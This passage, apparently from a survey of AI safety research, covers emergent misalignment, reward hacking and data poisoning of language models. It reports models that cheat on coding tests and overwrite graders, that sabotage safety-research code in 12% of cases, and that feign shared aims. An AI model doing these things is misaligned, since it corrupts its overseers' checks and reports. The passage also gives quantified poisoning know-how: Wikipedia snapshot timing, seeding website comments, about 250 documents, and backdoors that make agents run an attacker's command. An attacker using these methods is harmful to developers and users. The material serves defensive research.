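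Much of this damage also followed harmless fine-tuning, so the damage alone cannot explain why insecure code makes a model hostile. Mixing up its characters should make a model erratic, but it is unclear why the model would recommend crimes in particular. Costa and Vicente accept that the collapse could accompany a shift towards a darker character. That combination fits the evidence better than collapse alone.

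### Saying what the model does not believe

In the experiments so far, the training answers were mostly harmful to someone. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues tested answers that were false but harmless in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). They had Qwen3.6-27B write wrong answers to school mathematics problems, sorted these into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each level. The mildest answers were slightly off, such as 110 instead of 108, while the worst had nonsensical reasoning. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more wrong.

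The same pattern appeared with trivia, cooking and sport. One mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one from the worst level had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After fine-tuning, the models gave wrong answers of the kind they had seen, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this conflict between the answers a model gives and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

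More absurd answers also differ from milder ones in other ways, so a second experiment held the false claim fixed. The researchers made two datasets for each of 12 facts from recent news. One came from a model told to assert a false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a coherent account of a world in which that outcome was true. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning. Both datasets taught the model to state the same falsehood, but the one based on the coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Within each dataset, misalignment was higher where a probe showed that the model still represented the true fact as true.

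The persona account can easily accommodate this. Someone who asserts a claim they know is false is lying, and is more likely to behave badly elsewhere than someone who is sincerely mistaken. The models' activations did shift most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. But the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was an inference about a liar or some other effect of the internal conflict, and the two datasets also differed in wording.

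A developer might cause misalignment while updating a model's knowledge, using text that looks harmless to any reader. One safety filter flagged at least three quarters of the examples in datasets of bad medical and financial advice, but at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets.

### How far a learned behaviour spreads

The amount of spread is less erratic than the variety of explanations might suggest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and measured unsafe answers on other subjects. If p is the rate of unsafe answers on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, then for each pair of subjects

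$$\Phi^{-1}(q)\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. The slope β measures how fast misbehaviour spreads as the model learns it. Roughly the same line fitted all five models, but it predicted a model left out of the fitting only moderately well.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or other standard settings mostly moved a model along its line, so a model that spread less unsafe behaviour had usually also learned less of it. Changing which layers were trained altered the line's slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe medical advice and tested them on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 if they trained only the three earliest layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. With an intercept of −0.5, chosen here for illustration, a model that gives unsafe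 medical answers 97.7% of the time would give unsafe repair advice 78% of the time at the steeper slope and 59% at the shallower one.

Neither account of emergent misalignment predicted this difference between layers. Predictable spread fits the idea that fine-tuning changes something the model uses across many subjects. That could be a representation of a character, or shared weights that don't represent one. For sycophancy, training early rather than late layers made little difference, so the layer effect does not extend to every trait.

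The persona account is the best supported of these explanations, mainly because of the security-course control and the experiments that add or remove a character directly. Forgetting and other side effects also seem to contribute, and their share probably varies with the model and the data. The resulting aims are generalised goals in the sense used earlier.

### Why staying close to an imitator is not enough

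Fine-tuning on examples still teaches a model to reproduce text. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's own outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more probable, even if no person would have produced them. The score rarely matches exactly what the developers want, so the model may find outputs that score well and do harm. A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving away from the predictor it started as, using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler):

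$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here π(a) is the probability that the rewarded model takes action a, and β(a) is the original predictor's probability for it (this β is not the slope above). The divergence is zero if the two always agree. If the predictor would take an action one time in 1,000 and the rewarded model always takes it, the divergence is about 10 bits. If the predictor would never take that action, the divergence is infinite. The penalty therefore seems to rule out anything the predictor would never do.

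Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection is weaker than it looks. The developers want the model to stay close to trustworthy people, but the penalty keeps it close only to an imitation of them. Suppose these people would never take a certain dangerous action, and the imitator, which can't rule the action out, gives it a probability of 1%. By the usual measure this is an excellent imitator, because the people's divergence from it is only about 0.015 bits. Yet a model trained with rewards can take the dangerous action every time and diverge from the imitator by 6.6 bits, although its divergence from the people would be infinite.

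Their main theorem shows that this problem is worst in new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that, like the predictor in Christiano's argument, weighs every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour by its length. Their argument has four steps.

1. Every explanation has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts whatever actions bring nearly the most reward.
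2. The twin's program needs some extra length, Δ bits, to describe the event and the reward and to search for such actions.
3. Until the event occurs, both explanations make the same predictions, so no amount of data can count against the twin. Together, the twins keep at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
4. When the event does occur, the rewarded model can therefore start to act as the twins predict, at a total cost of no more than about Δ bits.

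If Δ is 30, the model's total divergence is at most 30 bits, however long it pursues reward. A penalty that allowed 0.01 bits of divergence per token would permit 30 bits over 3,000 tokens. More demonstrations barely help, because the limit doesn't depend on their number. They only make it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and that difficulty grows extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

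The theorem shows that some policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while incurring only a modest penalty. It doesn't show that training would find that policy, and the policy is dangerous only if such high rewards require dangerous actions. No one can build the ideal imitator, so to see whether the argument might apply to real networks, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a language model, with a KL penalty that tied it to the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art predictor. The base model still gave simple behaviours some probability, and the reinforcement learning exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. It supports the claim that an imitator will keep giving simple behaviours some probability, but not the claim that policies with nearly the highest reward are simple.

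### Cheating that turned into sabotage

Training with rewards can also bring out goals that were not rewarded. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might make a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a pre-trained model information about such tricks, then rewarded it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because the tricks would work on them.

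The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. None of this earned reward during training. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

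MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks, so these results don't show how often normal training would go wrong this way. Golechha and colleagues have since reproduced some of the effect outside Anthropic's training, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used their test questions. Anthropic's most revealing finding resembles the security-course control. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment largely disappeared. The reward was the same in both cases, but cheating was no longer evidence of a bad character when the instructions allowed it.

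### Whether good behaviour would survive a shift to reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks results from today's assistants are falsely reassuring. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) and related essays, he argues that these assistants behave decently mainly because they imitate people. A network trained on text in which people apologise becomes more likely to apologise in similar contexts, whether or not apologising achieves anything, just as it picks up human spelling mistakes.

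A system that learns from reward alone has no such reason to behave like a person. It might see a thousand people apologise and learn only that apologies sometimes placate others. It would then apologise or lie, depending on which brought more reward. People also learn from reward, but Byrnes believes that innate social drives make them care about one another, and nobody yet knows how to build such drives into a machine. He expects the most powerful future systems to depend far more on reward than on imitation, and he thinks the decency that assistants got from human text would be lost in that change.

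On the persona selection view, reward training starts from a network that has learned many human characters, and it changes which one the assistant plays. It can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally. Anthropic's result supports this view. Sabotage was never rewarded, but it still depended on whether the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The instructions should not have had this effect if reward had simply displaced what the model learned from people, so the human meaning of cheating still shaped what the model became. By the same reasoning, rewarding honest work could make an assistant more honest in general.

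How long this inheritance lasts depends partly on how strongly the reward acts. Suppose training maximises a reward r minus λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

$$\pi(a)\propto\beta(a)\cdot 2^{\,r(a)/\lambda}$$

The first factor comes from imitation and the second from reward. Suppose the original model reports a failed test honestly 99% of the time and hides it 1% of the time, and hiding it earns one more unit of reward than reporting it. If λ is 1, the trained model hides the failure 2% of the time. If λ is 0.1, training the same original model produces one that hides the failure 91% of the time.

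The reply to Byrnes is therefore convincing for moderate training with rewards that a model can get honestly. It is weaker for long training in which deception increases the reward, because the reward then works against the inherited habit, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests that a KL penalty may not protect the habit in new situations. Still, Byrnes has not shown that the habit must disappear. An experiment could test his claim by rewarding a model for results over a long period, with no reward for kindness or cruelty, and measuring whether its kindness towards people fades.

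## How much poisoned text it takes, and whether the effect survives later training

The researchers who fine-tuned models on insecure code controlled the training. An attacker usually doesn't, and can only put text where a developer might collect it. For the attack to work, enough of that text has to reach the training set to change the model, and the change has to survive the developer's post-training.

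### Who can place text in a training set

Pre-training data is the easiest for an attacker to reach, because much of it comes from the open web. Later stages are harder. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that companies often check the later datasets by hand, which nobody can do for trillions of tokens of web text. But developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, though few people have studied how practical that would be. A dishonest rater could also poison preference data by repeatedly marking the wrong response as the accepted one.

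Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker could alter the training data and studied what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an attacker could do so. One uses image datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures separately. When the domain name of a listed site expires, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. For $60, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

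The other way used Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in the copy, even if an editor removes it from the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English articles this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They expected limits on editing to keep a real attacker below these figures. They made no changes to Wikipedia themselves, and they knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. After they warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they studied, six added checks that downloaded files match the originals.

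How much this matters depends on Wikipedia's share of the training set. Zhang and colleagues used a collection in which Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the data, so an attacker could have reached almost 0.3% of the whole. In a newer collection, Dolma 3, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. (One figure is a share of the data and the other a share of the documents, so they are only roughly comparable.)

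Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at a broader route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their text into stored copies of the pages and ran these through the software that prepares training data. The inserted text survived the conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the converted pages then passed the quality filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

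$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. To get 250 poisoned pages into a training set, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The estimate rests on one set of filters, and it may be too high if sites block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because their text does not appear in the pages that crawlers save.

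### Attempts outside the laboratory

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is openly trying to poison training data. It asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to corrupted text. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, research on how little poison an attack needs helped inspire the campaign. Futurism reports a claim that its members work for major US AI companies, but describes the damage only as theoretically possible. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* presents such efforts as both a protest and a real security concern.

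The clearest reported effects involve live search, not training. An assistant with a search tool fetches web pages when a user asks a question and adds their text to its input. The model's weights stay the same, and a false claim drops out of the answers once the search stops returning the page. Text planted for training has to get through collection and filtering, and its effect may not appear until a new model comes out months later. But it can then affect the model wherever people use it, even after the page is gone.

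Arab48's *دراسة تحذّر من سهولة التلاعب بمخرجات الذكاء الاصطناعي عبر محتوى المستخدمين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, describes a Cornell University study in which a 13-word passage could be enough to sway some answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search. A single promotional comment on Reddit led AI search to recommend a restaurant. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that spreads false claims for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* describes marketers' fears that rivals will plant bad reviews of their products.

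One comment can be enough in these cases because a search may return only a handful of pages. In a training set, the same comment would be one of billions of documents. Turning off the search tool and asking again can help show whether a claim came from search or training. If the model still makes the claim, it may have learned it in training.

The search cases therefore don't show that anyone has poisoned a commercial model's training. But the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since companies rarely publish their training data and a backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears.

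### A share of the data or a number of documents

Zhang and colleagues were the first to poison language models during pre-training and then turn them into assistants. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) on 100 billion tokens, and drew 0.1% of these, about 100 million tokens, from poisoned documents. Each model learned one of four behaviours. Three needed a trigger: writing gibberish, repeating the user's private instructions, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, which needed no trigger, was a false belief or a bias, such as being wrong about which of two rivers is longer or always preferring one brand of printer.

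They then repeated the gibberish experiment with less poisoned text. Poisoning 0.01% of the tokens worked about as well as poisoning 0.1%, and poisoning 0.001%, or one million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size they tested, while 100 were too few. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, again planting gibberish, and kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its training set grew. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. If an attack instead had to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models would be hard to poison, because 0.001% of ten trillion tokens is 100 million tokens.

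The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, which makes the poisoned shares

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12\times 10^{9}}=0.0035\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{420{,}000}{260\times 10^{9}}\approx 0.00016\%$$

The largest model was trained on over twenty times as much clean text per poisoned document as the smallest, but the backdoor worked about as well. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor's effect by how much the trigger increased perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged, and every model trained with 250 poisoned documents ended with an increase above 200.

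The two studies agree fairly well on the absolute number of poisoned tokens needed. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with one million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000. Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 and failed with 168,000. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured it before.

A simple model shows why the number of documents could matter more than their share. Suppose that each poisoned document strengthens the link between trigger and response by an amount a, and that every document in the training set weakens the existing link by a small fraction d. If n poisoned documents lie evenly among N documents, the final strength is about

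$$s=\frac{n\,a}{N\,d}\left(1-e^{-dN}\right)$$

When dN is small, ordinary documents hardly affect the link and s is close to na, so only the number of poisoned documents matters. When dN is large, s is close to (n/N)(a/d), so the effect depends on the poisoned documents' share of the training data. Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them should do little to weaken the link, and dN plausibly stays small. Larger models may also learn more from each document, which would offset some of the weakening.

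Other experiments support this. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. How reliably it switched depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the trigger worked, and the results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

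Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its competitor in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. When 0.001% of the training text was poisoned, the preference rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest. Larger models also trained on more text, so the same share meant about 26,000 poisoned tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The bigger rise in the largest model is consistent with the amount of poison mattering more than its share, although that model may also have learned faster.

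Poisoning a larger model or planting a more complex behaviour may take more than 250 documents. The pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters and planted only very simple responses. The figure of 250 is also hard to apply to website comments, because the inserted text in Graf and colleagues' study averaged under 40 words, far less than a poisoned document of 1,680 tokens.

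### Whether later training removes the effect

Once the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued training the model to predict the next token, using only clean text, for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean examples. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

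Zhang and colleagues did test this, by training their poisoned models first on example answers and then on preferences. Three of the four behaviours survived:

- The gibberish backdoor worked for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, while without it the model's text was no more garbled than a clean model's.
- Models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their private instructions after the trigger than clean models did in response to a hand-written attack.
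- The planted beliefs and brand preferences still made the models favour the attacker's choice.

The backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted "sleeper agent" backdoors by fine-tuning and found that safety training did not remove them. One possible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data creates a stronger backdoor than poisoning a small share of the pre-training text. But the trigger still changed what Zhang and colleagues' models wrote, often into garbled text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, so a more capable model might have kept the backdoor.

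A backdoor can survive post-training because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. A model with the backdoor can answer every example as well as a model without it, so training doesn't directly favor either, as with the two IT assistants. Safety training is more likely to weaken a backdoor for harmful requests, because it teaches the model to refuse many such requests, and the refusals may carry over to requests with the trigger.

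This explanation doesn't account for all the results. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the planted preference mostly disappeared after fine-tuning on poison-free chat and safety examples. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, their largest base model favoured the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Zhang and colleagues had found that similar preferences lasted in models up to five times as large. The studies used different post-training data, but neither shows whether this or another difference between them explains the conflicting results.

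### A planted action in an agent

In the experiments above, the poison changed only what a model wrote. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used poison to plant an action, a single fixed command that would run the attacker's program on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, usually with 0.1% of the data poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands.

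The study compared two kinds of poisoned document. One kind contained conversations in which an assistant met the trigger and responded with the command. The other stated the rule in ordinary prose, without showing an assistant following it. The study also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which would have to reach the agent through something it reads, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, which could appear in a user's own request.

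Post-training used example answers, then preferences, then rewards for completing tasks. After each stage, Hu and colleagues gave the agent about 1,000 new requests containing the trigger and let it try each request 32 times. The attack counted as successful on a request if the agent wrote the command at least once. The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4-billion-parameter model (the unpoisoned model had one run).

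| Poisoned documents and trigger | After example answers | After preferences | After rewards | Share of single tries at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated, ordinary text | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rule stated, rare string | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Behaviour shown, ordinary text | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Behaviour shown, rare string | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No poison | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

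Stating the rule worked much better than showing the behaviour, perhaps because a model can apply a stated rule in situations it has not seen. Documents that state a rule also look more like ordinary text, so they are harder to filter out.

Post-training didn't remove the backdoor, and its first stage made the backdoor easier to detect. With the stated rule and the ordinary trigger, the success rate before post-training averaged 30.2%, and individual runs ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which the agent receives requests. After the example answers taught it that format, the average rose to 92.0%, and the lowest of the three runs reached 83.8%. A developer who tested only the base model might have missed the backdoor.

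Larger models were more vulnerable. With the stated rule and the ordinary trigger, the final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. But individual runs of the middle size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so chance has a large influence. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for brand preferences, which larger models lost more completely.

The unpoisoned models never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of tries when the trigger was absent. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor either, since poisoned and clean models with 4 billion parameters scored nearly the same before post-training (58.5% and 58.3%).

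The 32-try figures are useful for an attacker who gets many chances, but they overstate the danger in any one session. They also hide how much depends on the particular request. In one run with the rare string, the agent wrote the command in 3.96% of single tries. If that chance were the same for every request, 32 tries would produce at least one success for

$$1-(1-0.0396)^{32}\approx 73\%$$

of requests. The measured figure was 20.0%, so the backdoor worked repeatedly on some requests and hardly ever on most of the others.

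Smaller amounts of poison were much less effective. With the stated rule and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model responded to 0.8% of requests after training on 50,000 poisoned documents and to 1.4% after training on 2,500. Each figure comes from a single run, and Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance. The backdoor never appeared in five runs with 250 documents across all three model sizes.

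This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used. But the run with 2,500 documents had slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues used, and its success rate was still only 1.4%. Getting a model to take a fixed action even after post-training therefore seems to require far more poisoned text than getting a base model to produce gibberish.

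The 92.7% success rate required about 500,000 documents. At Graf and colleagues' rate for comments, an attacker would have to try about 380 million web pages to place that many. An attacker who published the text on their own websites might need fewer attempts, but publishing half a million documents is still a large operation. Larger models may need less poisoned text if the trend with model size continues, but nobody has tested this for an agent with more than 4 billion parameters.

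### Fixed responses and goals

None of these planted behaviours is yet a goal. Gibberish serves no purpose within the conversation. A model that favours one printer over another may help the attacker sell printers, but only the attacker wants to sell them. The agent's command could do serious harm, but the agent responds the same way every time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues define a goal as something that can be achieved by different means and lasts throughout the action. An agent with the goal of giving an attacker access would look for another way in if the first command failed. Hu and colleagues could not have detected this, because they counted only the one command. They leave open whether poisoning could plant a behaviour that adapts to its circumstances, such as adding a different hidden flaw to each program that a coding agent edits.

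The agent did generalise the condition for acting, although the action itself was fixed. With the ordinary trigger, it responded almost equally often to versions that had appeared in the poisoned documents and versions that had not (92.2% and 92.0% of requests after the first stage of post-training).

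## How poisoned text could tie ordinary language to a harmful goal

A trigger phrase that made the model write as a character with a harmful aim could do more harm than one that set off a fixed command, because the model could then pursue that aim in situations the attacker never foresaw. The mixture formula suggests that the attacker might not have to teach the model much, because a network trained on human text can already predict what fraudsters and saboteurs write. The planted text would only have to make such a character more probable when the phrase appears.

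How hard that is should depend on how often people already use the phrase innocently.

### Common phrases and rare ones

Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in which a harmful character uses a certain phrase. If the phrase also occurs 1,000,000 times in clean text, the planted uses make up

$$\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000+250}\approx 0.025\%$$

of the total. If it occurs only 10 times in clean text, they make up

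$$\frac{250}{10+250}\approx 96\%$$

A system that learned by counting would link the rare phrase almost entirely to the harmful character, but would give that character only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of appearing with the common phrase. To raise that chance to one in two, the attacker would need to plant a million uses of the common phrase. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for website comments, the attacker would have to try about 750 million pages. Greetings and thanks should therefore be very hard to tie to a harmful character, while an unusual name or an invented term should be much easier.

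Unlike a simple counter, a network predicts from the whole context, so its prediction depends on how often a harmful character appears given everything in the context, not just the phrase. Suppose the common phrase occurs together with a particular subject in only 10 clean documents, and all 250 planted documents use the phrase and are about that subject. Planted documents then make up 96% of those containing the combination, even if every word in it is common. The million clean uses of the phrase would even help the network learn to treat it as harmless elsewhere, since a network that reacted to the phrase alone would predict those uses badly.

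Networks also apply what they learn from one wording to similar wordings. Innocent uses of similar phrases may therefore help keep a rarely seen phrase from becoming tied to a harmful goal. Recent training can also outweigh older training, which a simple count of examples would not reflect.

In an earlier poisoning experiment, Hu and colleagues planted a command in agents and found that ordinary text worked far better as a trigger than a rare string of characters, which would be unexpected if the model were only counting. But the triggers also differed in how they would reach the agent, and ordinary words can form a rare combination. In another experiment, Graf and colleagues shifted a model's preferences between pairs of named competitors. In their smallest base model, cutting the poisoned share of the text 100-fold, from 0.1% to 0.001%, reduced the shift only about 6-fold, from 18.6 percentage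 points to 3.0. Counting could also produce this result if the larger dose already made up most of what the model read about those names. Neither experiment planted the same behaviour behind phrases of different frequencies while keeping everything else the same, which would be a better test.

### Acting on a description

A model can act on a fact that its training documents merely state, so planted documents need not show anyone behaving badly. Researchers call this *out-of-context learning*. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Taken out of context* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked how Pangolin would reply to an everyday question. The correct reply was in German, although the prompt didn't mention German and no training document showed Pangolin replying.

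A model fine-tuned on copies of a single description had an accuracy of about 0%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. When paraphrases replaced a tenth of the copies, accuracy rose significantly above 2%, though the number of documents stayed the same. So the effect does not depend only on the number of documents.

The models also sometimes succeeded when the prompt named only the company that made Pangolin, which required them to combine two documents. Larger models did better. In a simpler test of recall, models learned to favour whichever source had been more reliable, so text from an unreliable source might influence them less.

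A habit of cheating is closer to a goal than a narrow skill like answering in German. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments at Anthropic. The researchers had a model write one set of documents about an imaginary situation in which Claude often cheats to get high scores, and another set in which Claude never does. Both sets discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. One of their most capable models cheated on 4.7% of test tasks before training on either set. This rose to 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents in which it never does.

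Realistic post-training removed the worst effects. For example, attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code fell to zero or nearly zero. Small increases in milder cheating and in flattery sometimes remained. The documents about a cheating Claude contained 150 million tokens, about 350 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The study is therefore better evidence of what descriptions can do than of what an attacker could manage.

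### Harmless facts that add up to a character

Training data can convey a villain's character through facts that each look innocent, which might attract less attention than a description of the villain. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends an experiment from *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025). The training set combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers fitted Adolf Hitler's life, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Only the 90 personal questions came with an unusual formatting instruction.

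After this fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When the formatting instruction was present, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The planted examples made up just 2.9% of the training set, but they were the only ones with that instruction.

As with the examples of flawed code, weak evidence can add up. If Hitler is ten times as likely as anyone else to give each answer, and the answers are independent, six of them raise the odds that the speaker is Hitler from one in a million to even. Someone who checks the answers one at a time sees only weak evidence.

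The examples in this experiment contained the cue but not the harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues use the term *inductive backdoor* for a stronger case, in which the model learns both the trigger and the response by generalising.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that learned a character from examples on one subject also showed it in answers about health, careers and car maintenance. But an evil character carried over less strongly than a flattering one or one that made up facts. A character's name or manner is weak evidence of its goals. Misaligned answers to unrelated questions are better evidence, and in the Hitler experiment they were much less common than answers that gave Hitler's name.

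### Everyday words that become triggers by accident

A trigger can form even if nobody chooses one. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions for detecting emergent misalignment. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. They call this *conditional misalignment*, and found it after several kinds of training that seemed to have prevented or removed emergent misalignment.

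| Fine-tuning data | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Good chat answers mixed with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | A request to answer as a piece of code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers (GPT-4o) | A request to answer as a piece of code | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
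| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A statement that the answer is for a class | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

The fish result illustrates why simply counting examples can mislead. The pre-training text presumably contained millions of harmless mentions of fish, but every fish recipe in the new data was poisonous. The recent examples were enough to create a link, though the low rates suggest they did not simply replace what the model had learned before.

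The last row qualifies the result of the security-course control, which is part of the case for the persona account of emergent misalignment. Giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code seems to have confined GPT-4.1's misalignment to similar requests instead of preventing it. GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the same test was only 0.3%.

A cue's wording can matter more than its meaning. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with an inoculation prompt instructing the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In seven of ten training runs, the model called itself Hitler nearly every time with that instruction and at most 1% of the time without it.

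An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought back the Hitler persona at a substantial rate. A request to be funny when role-playing did too, although the rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 90% in others. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only close variants of it had this effect. An innocent sentence can thus act as a trigger because it shares words with the training text, but it's hard to predict which sentences will.

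How far a behaviour spreads beyond its cue depends partly on how close the training context is to the assistant's usual character. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers trained a model to respond in an unusual role, such as "Competitor", much as it would without one, and then trained it to cheat in that role. Without the first step, the cheating stayed mostly within the role, where it was 34.6 points higher on their measure than outside it. Adding the first step reduced that gap to 2.0 points.

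This suggests that an attacker would have difficulty hiding a harmful goal behind everyday language. The assistant's usual character appears in everyday conversation, so a goal learned there may show up everywhere, including in ordinary safety tests. Tying the goal to an unusual context would hide it better, but users would trigger it less often.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

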